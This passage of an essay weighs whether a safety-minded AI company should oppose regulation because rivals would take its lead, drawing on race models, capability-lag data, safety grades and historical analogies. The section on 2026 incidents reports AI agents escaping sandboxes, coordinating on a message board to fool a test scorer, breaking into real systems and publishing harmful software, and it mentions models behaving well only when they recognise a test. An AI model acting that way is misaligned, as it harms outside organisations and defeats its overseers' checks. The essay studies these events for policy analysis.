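In their model, AI that is already past the threshold stays dangerous while companies pause, so treating delay as safe makes some rules look better than they are. Under the heavy rule where Birch picks up half of the lost lead, the other half becomes a 0.1 chance of delay. If that delay carried a 5% risk of catastrophe, the total risk would be 0.187 instead of 0.182.

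A company's place in the race may also affect how careful it is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. If companies behave similarly, a rule that puts Alder behind may weaken the caution that made its lead worth protecting, which would raise *a*. But Birch may also take more risks if it falls further behind, so keeping Alder well ahead also has dangers. People playing an idealized game have much less to lose than a company does, so the experiment is better evidence that these effects exist than of how large they are.

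Companies can also cancel part of a safety gain by going faster. In Gan's scenario, when safety research becomes more productive, companies that are free to race speed up and lose between 26% and 34% of the improvement. If a rule bound both companies but let them choose their speed, and they lost 30% of its benefit this way, the total risk would be 0.144 instead of 0.128, which is still lower than without the rule.

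Replaceability can change too. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, models two companies that share the risk of a disaster that would end both their profits. When that risk is high enough, their contest is a stag hunt. They coordinate more easily when each can quickly see what the other is doing, so *r* could be lower for a slowdown that Birch can observe than for one that Alder keeps secret.

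All the inputs are guesses, and guesses about the danger of AI vary widely. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% to 75%, depending on the lead time and political will available for safety work. Gan runs the same scenario with a 75% risk and a 25% risk, and notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. But if *a*, *b*, *x* and *y* are all ten times too high, the total risk is ten times lower and the same rules still do harm. Two people can therefore disagree about how likely doom is and still agree about a bill, as long as they agree on how the companies compare and what share of the danger the bill removes.

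Mistakes about *d* are more serious when a rule applies to Alder alone. Raising *d* from 0.02 to 0.06 makes the light rule slightly harmful instead of helpful, and probably no one can estimate a company's chance of leading that precisely. A rule that also improves Birch's AI leaves much more room for error. With *x* at 0.02 and *y* at 0.10, it would do harm only if it lowered Alder's 0.6 chance of leading by more than 0.43.

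## Whether a rival would fill the gap

Replaceability (P1) is a claim about how much of the gap a rival would fill and how soon. When Alder slows, Birch gains some share of the lead Alder gives up (the *r* of the model), and needs some time to build what Alder would have built. Glover's scientist faced a simple version of this, because an equally qualified applicant was waiting for the same job. AI companies are less alike. Some trail the leader by weeks and others by more than half a year, and those further back rely partly on copying the ones in front.

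### How far apart the developers are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models on 3 December, using the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The index scores old and new models on one scale. An open-weight model's lag is the number of days between a publicly available closed model first scoring as high and the open-weight model's weights becoming public. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had a lag of 175 days.

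By 3 December Kimi's lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed. The measured lag grows each day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so it is shorter just after a release than just before one. Kimi had also only caught up with a September model. It scored 337, while the leader by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lags longer.

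The gap is wider on cybersecurity. In October, Barry estimated it at 6-7 months for Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on the index, between closed models that OpenAI released in March (157) and April (162). The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

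Two other groups get similar results. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer Z.ai, found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks by itself five months after Anthropic announced the first model able to do so. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, puts two slightly older open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

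The trend in general ability is less clear. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of tasks they can complete, and that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train models toward public tests, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

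The leading closed laboratories are much closer to each other. On 23 October Epoch AI's general index had Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied at 169, another OpenAI model at 168, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. Gemini had tied Claude Fable 5.1, which by Raschka's dates came out on 1 September. Google released Gemini to the public on 13 October, so it was about six weeks behind on Raschka's method. Its 3-point gap on the index also amounts to about six weeks, since Epoch AI equates 8 points with about four months. On 9 November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, which is a lead of two and a half months by the same conversion.

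P1 is therefore fairly strong when the rival is another leading American company. When the rival is a Chinese or open-weight developer, "nearly as soon" means something between two months and most of a year, and forecasts of the delay quickly go out of date. Amodei said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out that ten weeks later, in July, Moonshot released a model that rivaled American ones on key benchmarks. This doesn't contradict his estimate, because the benchmarks measured more than hacking, but it would have surprised anyone who took the estimate to cover AI abilities in general.

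### How followers keep up

These lags are short considering how little computing power the followers have. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) adds that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined.

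Followers can make up part of the difference by copying methods, either from published research or by inferring how a new model was made. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less computing power. Followers can also ask a leader's model a huge number of questions and train their own model on the answers, a practice usually called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that a follower can distill a strong reasoning model from about 4 billion tokens (fragments of text), and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

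Distillation has limits. When researchers distilled DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, close to the original's 79.8%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. A distilled model may do well on particular tests and worse in general, and learning to reason still seems to require a lot of the follower's own trial and error. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation makes a tenfold gap in computing power several times smaller without closing it. Epoch AI thinks copying methods helps less, because leaders also copy from followers, and a follower that learned a method instantly would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

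If followers depend on leaders, slowing the leaders should also slow the followers. ChinaTechNews's *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) summarizes an analysis that compares the United States to a speedboat and China to the water skier behind it, who slows when the boat does.

The comparison is only partly right. A skier cannot catch up with the boat, but a company can reach the leader's present level by using what the leader has already released. It can't go further by copying. Suppose Birch is three months behind when Alder stops for two years, and moves at half speed once it has nothing left to copy. Birch still draws level after three months, but it takes 27 months to reach the level Alder would have reached in a year, instead of the 15 it would need at full speed. Alder loses its lead in either case, but Birch's slower pace gives the world an extra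 year before Birch's AI is as dangerous as Alder's would have been.

The example assumes that Alder is the only company worth copying. If Alder stops by itself, Birch can still learn from Google and OpenAI, so it loses little. If a law slows every leading American company, a Chinese follower has less to learn from. Followers' dependence on leaders therefore weakens P1 much more as an argument against a national law than as an argument against one company stopping by itself. The effect also depends on what the law delays. A required test before release keeps a new model's outputs from followers until the test ends, so part of the delay passes to them.

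Leaders can reduce how much rivals borrow from their research, even without a law. Grace suggests that a laboratory could slow others by publishing less, and notes that the physicist Leó Szilárd and his colleagues arranged to hold back nuclear research in the 1940s so it would not help Germany.

### What happens when the borrowing stops

In the autumn of 2026, the United States began a partial test of whether rivals would fill the gap, though it restricted the followers instead of slowing the leaders. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that the American government and American AI companies were clamping down on tactics that Chinese developers had long relied on. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects to leave twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources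 in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind.

Longer intervals between releases would increase the lag. If Moonshot's next major model also came out 64 days behind, the company's lag just before that release would be about eight months with a six-month interval and fourteen with a twelve-month one. These are expectations, though, some of them from people who might want the curbs lifted, and the effects will take months to show in released models.

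There is also evidence that followers can make progress on their own. DeepSeek invented training and design methods that others now use, and a shortage of computing power pushes companies to use it efficiently. China may eventually make enough good chips of its own. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, points out that Chinese AI companies took off after Beijing regulated AI, so rules at home did not stop them from closing in on America.

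A steady lag of three or four months doesn't show whether the followers depend on the leaders, because two independent programs moving at the same speed would also stay a steady distance apart. The lag hasn't been perfectly steady, either. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, averaged four benchmarks and found open models far behind in the Llama 2 era, at 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024 DeepSeek V3 had almost caught up with GPT-4o, at 94.1 against 95.5. The best test would be for every leader to slow at once while the followers carried on, but that hasn't happened. OpenAI's pause in 2026 showed little about dependence because the other leaders kept releasing models.

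### Carbon leakage

Economists have studied the same claim about climate policy for decades. They define the leakage rate as the increase in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home. If a country cuts 100 tons and other countries emit 14 tons more as a result, the rate is 14%. Senator Ford's prediction about the Kyoto Protocol implies a rate above 100%.

Most estimates of leakage are far lower. *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) pooled 25 modeling studies and found typical leakage rates of 5% to 25%, with an average of 14%. With a charge on the carbon in imports, the average fell to 6%. *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) found no evidence of leakage in actual trade under the European Union's carbon market. That result is weaker than it sounds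 because carbon prices were low for much of the period and the most exposed factories received free permits.

A few models support Ford. Mustafa Babiker (2005), in *Climate Change Policy, Market Structure, and Carbon Leakage*, got a leakage rate as high as 130% by assuming that heavy industry could move easily and that its products were the same wherever companies made them. But Reyer Gerlagh and Onno Kuik (2014), in *Spill or Leak?*, found that leakage can be negative if cleaner technology spreads abroad, because countries outside the policy then cut their emissions too. The results depend on how easily the activity moves and on what others learn from those who hold back, and both matter for AI.

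However, the average of 14% is a poor guess for *r*. Emissions add up, so a country that prevents 86 tons out of 100 has prevented most of the harm. But if the danger comes from one very capable model, a single rival that builds it is enough, however many other companies stay out. Moving a cement plant also takes years and a great deal of money, whereas Birch already has its laboratory. The climate evidence counts against the assumption that a rival always makes up the whole difference, but it doesn't show how much Birch would make up.

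### The slave trade

Members of Parliament who opposed ending the British slave trade made almost exactly the claim in P1. Britain was one of the two largest carriers of enslaved Africans across the Atlantic. These members argued that if Britain withdrew, other nations would take over the trade, and Britain would give up its profits without helping anyone in Africa.

William Pitt, the prime minister, answered them in the Commons on 2 April 1792. He asked how anyone would ever end the trade if every nation had to "wait till the concurrence of all the world shall have been obtained". He said no country was more guilty than Britain, and none was more likely to be followed if it stopped first. He added that other countries could use the same argument and ask why they should stop when Britain had not. Pitt was claiming that *r* depends on who goes first. The Commons voted only for gradual abolition,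 the Lords let the matter drop, and Parliament did not ban the trade until 1807.

Historians have since reconstructed the traffic from shipping records. The table uses estimates from the *Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade Database*, which David Eltis, David Richardson and colleagues built. The figures are the number of people put on board in Africa, in thousands, rounded to the nearest ten thousand people.

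| Flag of the ship | 1776–1800 | 1801–1825 | 1826–1850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | 750 | 280 | 0 |
| Portuguese and Brazilian | 670 | 1,160 | 1,300 |
| French | 430 | 140 | 70 |
| Spanish | 10 | 170 | 400 |
| Others | 150 | 130 | 0 |
| All | 2,010 | 1,880 | 1,770 |

Pitt's opponents were largely right about the next forty years. Between the first period and the last, the number of people carried on British ships fell from about 750,000 to zero, while the number carried on all other ships rose by about 510,000, roughly two thirds of the British number. The comparison is crude because much else changed. The revolution in Haiti destroyed the largest French market, and sugar and coffee planters in Cuba and Brazil wanted more and more enslaved workers. British traders would probably have sold to those planters too, so without abolition the total might have grown instead of falling slightly.

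Abolishing the slave trade worked best where Britain also governed the buyers. British colonies stopped importing captives from Africa almost completely, and foreign ships could not legally replace the British ones there. The trade grew in Brazil and Cuba, which were outside British law. In 1806, a year before the full ban, Parliament stopped British merchants from supplying foreign colonies, much as America now restricts the chips and model outputs that its rivals use.

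Pitt was right in the end, though only because Britain did far more than set an example. It paid Spain £400,000 in 1817 as part of a treaty against the slave trade, and its navy seized about 1,600 ships and freed some 150,000 people. Brazil enforced a ban in 1850, after British warships entered its harbors, and the trade to Cuba died out in the 1860s. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimate that the effort cost Britain nearly 2% of national income a year for sixty years.

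The record supports a law that binds one country when that country is prepared to keep pressing others to follow. It gives little reason to expect that the country's example will stop a rival within a few months, which is as long as most AI leads last.

Grace collects cases in which rivals did not fill the gap. Scientists in many countries could work on human cloning or on editing the genes of embryos, and either might make a country more competitive, but hardly anyone does, even without an explicit agreement. When a researcher in China edited the genes of babies, China imprisoned him, and other countries did not rush to take up the work because they had similar worries. The slave trade, by contrast, had eager buyers, and the governments that took it over had no such worries. AI also has eager buyers, and it is unclear how far the governments and companies trailing the leader share its fears.

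### Close rivals and a useful lead

The measured leads are a problem for Alder's case, because a law can't take away more safety time than Alder's lead provides. If the law delays Alder more than Birch, Alder loses safety time equal to the extra delay or its lead, whichever is shorter.

If a domestic rival were six weeks behind, as Google was in October, a law that delayed Alder by four extra months would put Alder behind, but it would lose only six weeks of safety time, because that was its whole lead. If a foreign rival were six months behind, a law that delayed Alder by six weeks would also take away six weeks of safety time, leaving Alder four and a half months ahead. Alder loses a lot of safety time only if both its lead and the delay are long. Its chief executive is tempted to describe Birch as close when explaining why the law is dangerous and as distant when explaining what the lead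 is for.

A lead of several months can be useful. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build complete cyberattacks, to trusted defenders. Fasano and colleagues say they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models arrived. But a short delay would not have erased that lead.

A company with a very short lead also can't be very cautious without losing it, as Decker argues, so the months of testing that made Alder the careful developer would already have erased its lead. But delaying one stage of the work doesn't always set a company back much. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays the arrival of dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days, because its other research continues.

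The difficulty disappears if a small lead is decisive. The order of arrival then determines the outcome, so a law that delayed Alder by six weeks and lost it first place could be a disaster. AI that speeds up research makes this more plausible. Epoch AI notes that the leading companies can run more of the best models on their own research, which may widen the gap even if the difference in computing power stays the same. If research ran ten times faster than today, a six-week lead would equal sixty weeks of progress at today's pace, and possibly sixty weeks of safety work as well.

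This defense creates another problem for the argument, because first place changes hands often when leads are that short. Anthropic and OpenAI shared it in October, and Anthropic held it alone in November. Even if the legislature did nothing, Alder could not count on being in front at the decisive moment. The more decisive a small lead is, the more of the danger comes from the race itself, and the stronger the case for a rule that slows everyone near the front.

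A short delay can also matter a great deal if safety work is useful only once it is finished. If making a model safe takes three months, a company with a lead of three and a half months would no longer have enough time if a law delayed it by one month. Anyone making this argument needs to know roughly how long the work takes, and nobody does. If Lifland is right that it takes many years, no lead measured in 2026 is long enough, and America would lose its lead if it alone paused for that long. Whether a rival would fill the gap would then depend on how fast Chinese companies could progress with no American models to copy and few American chips.

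## Whether the careful developer is safer

A lead is worth protecting only if the company that has it would build safer AI than the company that would take it. This difference is the safety gap (P2), and so far only Alder's chief executive has vouched for it. Outsiders have begun to grade the real companies, and several accidents in 2026 provided a rougher test of how their models behave when the controls around them fail.

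### Grading the companies

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and it published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and arranged it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded the companies against fixed standards in the domains they knew, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale where an A is worth 4 points and a C is worth 2.

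The table shows four of the domains. "Safety frameworks" covers companies' published rules on which dangers would make them add safeguards or stop. "Existential safety" covers their plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B− | D+ | B |
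| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | D | C− |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C− | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | D− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | D− | F | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D− | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

Anthropic leads overall and in five of the six domains, but how much this helps Alder's case depends on the rival. OpenAI and Google, which are close enough to take the lead within weeks, score within 0.7 points of Anthropic. They earned the same C+ for risk assessment, and no company got above a D+ for existential safety. The large gaps are between these three and companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which are mostly further from taking the lead. The panel did not grade Moonshot, the maker of the best open-weight model.

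The grades also partly measure openness. The institute relied mostly on public documents and could not check what companies said about themselves, so a secretive company with good practices would look much like a company with bad ones. Answering the institute's survey was itself one of the indicators, and the four of the nine companies that didn't answer took the bottom four places. Companies seldom disclose how well they protect their models' weights from theft, so the institute could not assess this. The overall score also gives the domain that includes watermarks, user privacy and military work the same weight as existential safety.

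### When the controls failed

The worst accident of the year began about five weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence. During an OpenAI cybersecurity test, the company's models escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI to find out why. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

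Greenblatt (2026) gives the main numbers in a summary with the same title. On 8 July, one agent that could not solve its task legitimately set up a message board that agents in other sandboxes could read. Within hours, more than fifty agents had posted on it and found a general way to cheat on the test. About 1,200 agents used the board that week, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Some ended their runs to gather information for the others. In over 7% of the transcripts, agents made a command appear to produce output that it had not produced, though these were trials and easy to spot. The investigators found few attempts to deceive people. OpenAI limited the inquiry to the agents' behavior, mostly in that week, so the investigators did not judge the company's safeguards.

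Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and published the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six runs, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but Anthropic and its testing partner had left a connection open by mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility, concluded that it was in a simulation, and put harmful software on a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. A newer, unreleased model stopped when it recognized that its target was real.

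These incidents were less severe than OpenAI's. Six runs went wrong with no coordination between them, and the models used an open connection instead of breaking out through an unknown flaw. This favors Anthropic, but less than it appears to. As Anthropic later noted, its models had no need to hack their way out, so the incidents don't show whether they would have tried.

Anthropic's account of the cause also changed. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it named two alignment failures as well: the models explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

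Incident counts are an unreliable way to rank companies, because those that search harder find more. Neither of the two victims Anthropic first managed to reach had noticed anything. Anthropic's first search also missed some transcripts, and in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) the company reported a fourth break-in, from January, that it discovered only in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. According to the news site The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. A company with few known incidents may simply not have searched as widely.

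Amodei has the most to gain from the comparison but did not press it. In his September essay, he called it a mistake to dismiss the Hugging Face attack as one company's failure and urged every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it.

### Better procedures and lower risk

Alder's argument holds only if Alder's AI is less likely to cause a catastrophe, and good procedures are only indirect evidence of that. The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment by Anthropic on its training tasks. Companies train models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, and a badly designed task rewards cheating. In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them as faulty, and fixed those before using them again. Later it deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations based partly on the summer's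 incidents, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked simulated outside companies. Anthropic's ordinary models behaved far less badly in the same simulations.

The experiment links checking the tasks to a smaller tendency toward the behavior that caused trouble in July. But it compares Anthropic's training with a version that Anthropic made bad on purpose. OpenAI and Google may check their tasks too, and nobody has published the same comparison between companies.

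A developer with better safety procedures can be barely safer than its rival if those procedures look for the wrong faults. Suppose an untested model carries a 30% risk of catastrophe. Alder's tests remove 80% of the danger that testing can find, and Birch's remove 40%. If testing can find all of the danger, Alder's risk falls to 6% and Birch's to 18%. If testing can find only a tenth of it, perhaps because a capable model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, the risks are 27.6% and 28.8%. An inspector who graded the companies' tests would give each company the same grade in both cases.

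The panel gave the companies low marks for existential safety, which suggests that their procedures are weakest against the most serious dangers. Some panelists also doubted methods such as reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent, because detecting a problem does not prevent it.

### How racing narrows the gap

In the original model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, the most careful team is the one with the longest lead. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its progress is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the most progress wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

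A team scores 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins without a disaster, the team scores 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" toward the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the follower, where *e* is the enmity between the teams, so it won't cut its safety to win if *es* ≤ Δ. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, which is Δ/*e*, or 1 if its lead is bigger than the enmity. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8 and a 20% risk of disaster, while a lead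 of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% risk.

This supports part of Alder's case, since a law that shortened Alder's lead without binding Birch would make Alder less safe. But it counts against P2, because the two teams have the same values, and the leader would become just as reckless as the other team if it had the same short lead. In the model, the follower's enmity also limits the leader's safety, so Alder could have to cut corners because Birch was desperate to win, however well-meaning Alder was.

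In the model, the belief that "someone worse will" also raises the risk of disaster. Companies that think a rival's victory would be terrible, even with safe AI, have high enmity, and the higher the enmity, the less safely the winner builds. If the lead is 0.4 and enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, the risk of disaster rises from 20% to 60%.

Armstrong and his coauthors also found that extra teams can raise the danger, and so can information. In one case, two teams have an enmity of 1, and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capabilities, not even its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the risk is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the average risk is 67%, because teams that find they are close together cut their safety sharply. Public benchmarks give real companies this kind of information every few weeks.

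In this model everyone understands the danger exactly and suffers equally from a disaster, so no team is like Birch, which thinks the danger is imaginary. The model shows that a race can make teams reckless even when they don't differ in character, but because it leaves out teams like Birch, it can't show that all companies are equally reckless.

People behave somewhat like this in experiments. In the July 2026 study *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired participants and had them choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race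 lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

The results supported neither of the researchers' preregistered predictions. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing 60%, and people's general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people, and the strongest was imitation. A player's odds of choosing the unsafe option were 80% to 90% higher if the opponent had just chosen it.

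The finding in the title is shakier. When both players had just chosen safely, each step a player fell behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice. For a player who had just chosen the unsafe option against a safe opponent, the same estimates suggest that falling behind slightly lowered the odds. Unsafe choices also endangered only the player who made them.

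The evidence about imitation matters more for P2. A careful company facing a reckless one would become less careful, and the reckless company might improve, as Amodei hopes competitors will. Either change would make the difference between Alder and Birch smaller after a year of racing than it was when measured at the start.

### Whether a lead is spent on safety

Anthropic has given up training time and product work for safety. In February it threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was learning to game its rewards. In the spring it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. After the summer's incidents it halted some training for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described it as the second of the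 leading laboratories to reveal such a pause, after OpenAI.

Both companies paused after an accident, so those pauses are weak evidence of which is more careful. Anthropic's six-week delay in November is better evidence because no accident prompted it. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported the announcement eleven days after the company's stock market debut, which raised $81 billion, a record for an initial public offering. New shareholders would presumably have wanted the model sooner.

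Lifland estimates, though, that the delay sets progress back by only days, and a less noticed promise could matter more. Amodei committed Anthropic, as an experiment, to waiting 14 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. Lifland's group projects that if the company kept this up throughout a period of rapid AI progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. But Anthropic could easily abandon the experiment if a rival caught up.

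According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain dangers, and some now make pausing depend on what competitors do. The reviewers told Anthropic to reverse its change.

Accepting replaceability (P1) narrows the safety gap. A company that believes its rivals would carry on regardless has a good reason to drop any promise to stop unilaterally, but such a promise was a large part of what made it the careful developer. If Alder acts on this premise of its own argument whenever danger approaches, it will do roughly what Birch does when the difference between them was supposed to matter.

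### Small risk or too much either way

Even if Alder is safer and stays safer, its advantage could be too small to justify much, depending on how dangerous AI is when careful developers build it. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back. He concludes that with the right choices "we can make [the risks] very small".

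Lifland's group doubts that researchers are a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up the research, so it wants an international slowdown lasting many years. Lifland notes that Amodei's essay mentions international coordination only sparingly, as if a slowdown at home could be enough. The dispute is partly about how much researchers can learn from today's models. Amodei expects a great deal from an extra year or two of studying them, while Lifland expects the lessons to fall well short of what superintelligence would require.

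Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that with anything like current methods, a superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it. Developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI's behavior looks right, rather than writing its goals directly, so its goals will probably differ from the ones they intended. A superintelligence with even slightly different goals would have both reason and ability to take the resources people depend on. Developers could not learn from the first failure because nobody would survive it. On this view, Alder's months of testing don't matter. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, makes a milder claim, that a race could cause humanity to lose control of AI whichever country was ahead.

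These views lead to opposite conclusions about the same rule. Suppose a rule lowers Alder's chance of leading from 0.6 to 0.4, gives the difference to Birch, and has a 0.1 chance of leading to an agreement that stops everyone. The risks for each company are invented to match the three views.

| View | Risk if Alder leads | Risk if Birch leads | Total without the rule | Total with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
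| Good choices make the risk small | 2% | 30% | 13.2% | 16.9% |
| Careful developers are still very dangerous | 50% | 60% | 54.0% | 50.4% |
| Nearly fatal whoever builds it | 97% | 99% | 97.8% | 88.4% |

Birch is more dangerous than Alder in every row, so P2 is always true, but the rule does harm only in the first row. Whether the rule does harm depends on how much of the danger would remain if Alder built the AI. A company that opposes a rule because its rivals are worse therefore also has to believe that it can make its own AI quite safe.

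If Amodei is right that the risk depends on choices such as testing, monitoring and holding models back, a law can require many of the same choices from Birch. The part of the gap that a law can't close comes from qualities such as judgment, skill and sincerity, which are hard to write into rules and are also the hardest for outsiders to check.

### Every side thinks it is the good one

Vitalik Buterin objects to plan C because any competitor can believe that it is the good side and should hurry. He applies a standard from one of Scott Alexander's own old essays, which called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it is stronger in the hands of people who are right, whereas violence and rhetoric work equally well for everyone. Racing to build AI also works equally well for everyone. If companies follow the rule that careful developers should race, every company that thinks it is careful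 will race.

The industry's history suggests that the belief proves little. Elon Musk thought it would be very bad if DeepMind won, and he helped to found OpenAI. Several of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic, partly over safety. Musk founded xAI in 2023 after years of warning about AI, and the index's reviewers found no evidence that it has a meaningful safety team. Each new company added a competitor, and at least one became one of the least careful developers.

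Buterin's point is about what people can learn from a company's word, so it doesn't show that the companies are equally safe. In Alexander's example of Ukraine, both armies may believe they are right, but outsiders can still judge between them because they have evidence besides what the armies say. Suppose 95% of careful companies and 90% of reckless ones would call themselves the safer choice. If someone thought a company was equally likely to be careful or reckless, hearing that claim would raise their estimate that it is careful from 50% to only 51%. If instead 40% of careful companies and 10% of reckless ones would delay a model when nothing had gone wrong, seeing such a delay would raise the estimate from 50% to 80%. Anthropic's November delay is evidence of this second kind, but it is weaker if the delay set the company back only a few days, because a reckless company could accept that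 too.

Better evidence would come from an evaluator that no company controls giving every company's models the same test. Anthropic's simulations of the summer's incidents would be a good test to start with, since Anthropic has reported results only for its own models. Incident rates could also help if companies agreed on what counts as an incident, searched their records equally thoroughly, and published the number of runs. METR has asked companies to log incidents systematically and to open the most serious ones to deeper investigation.

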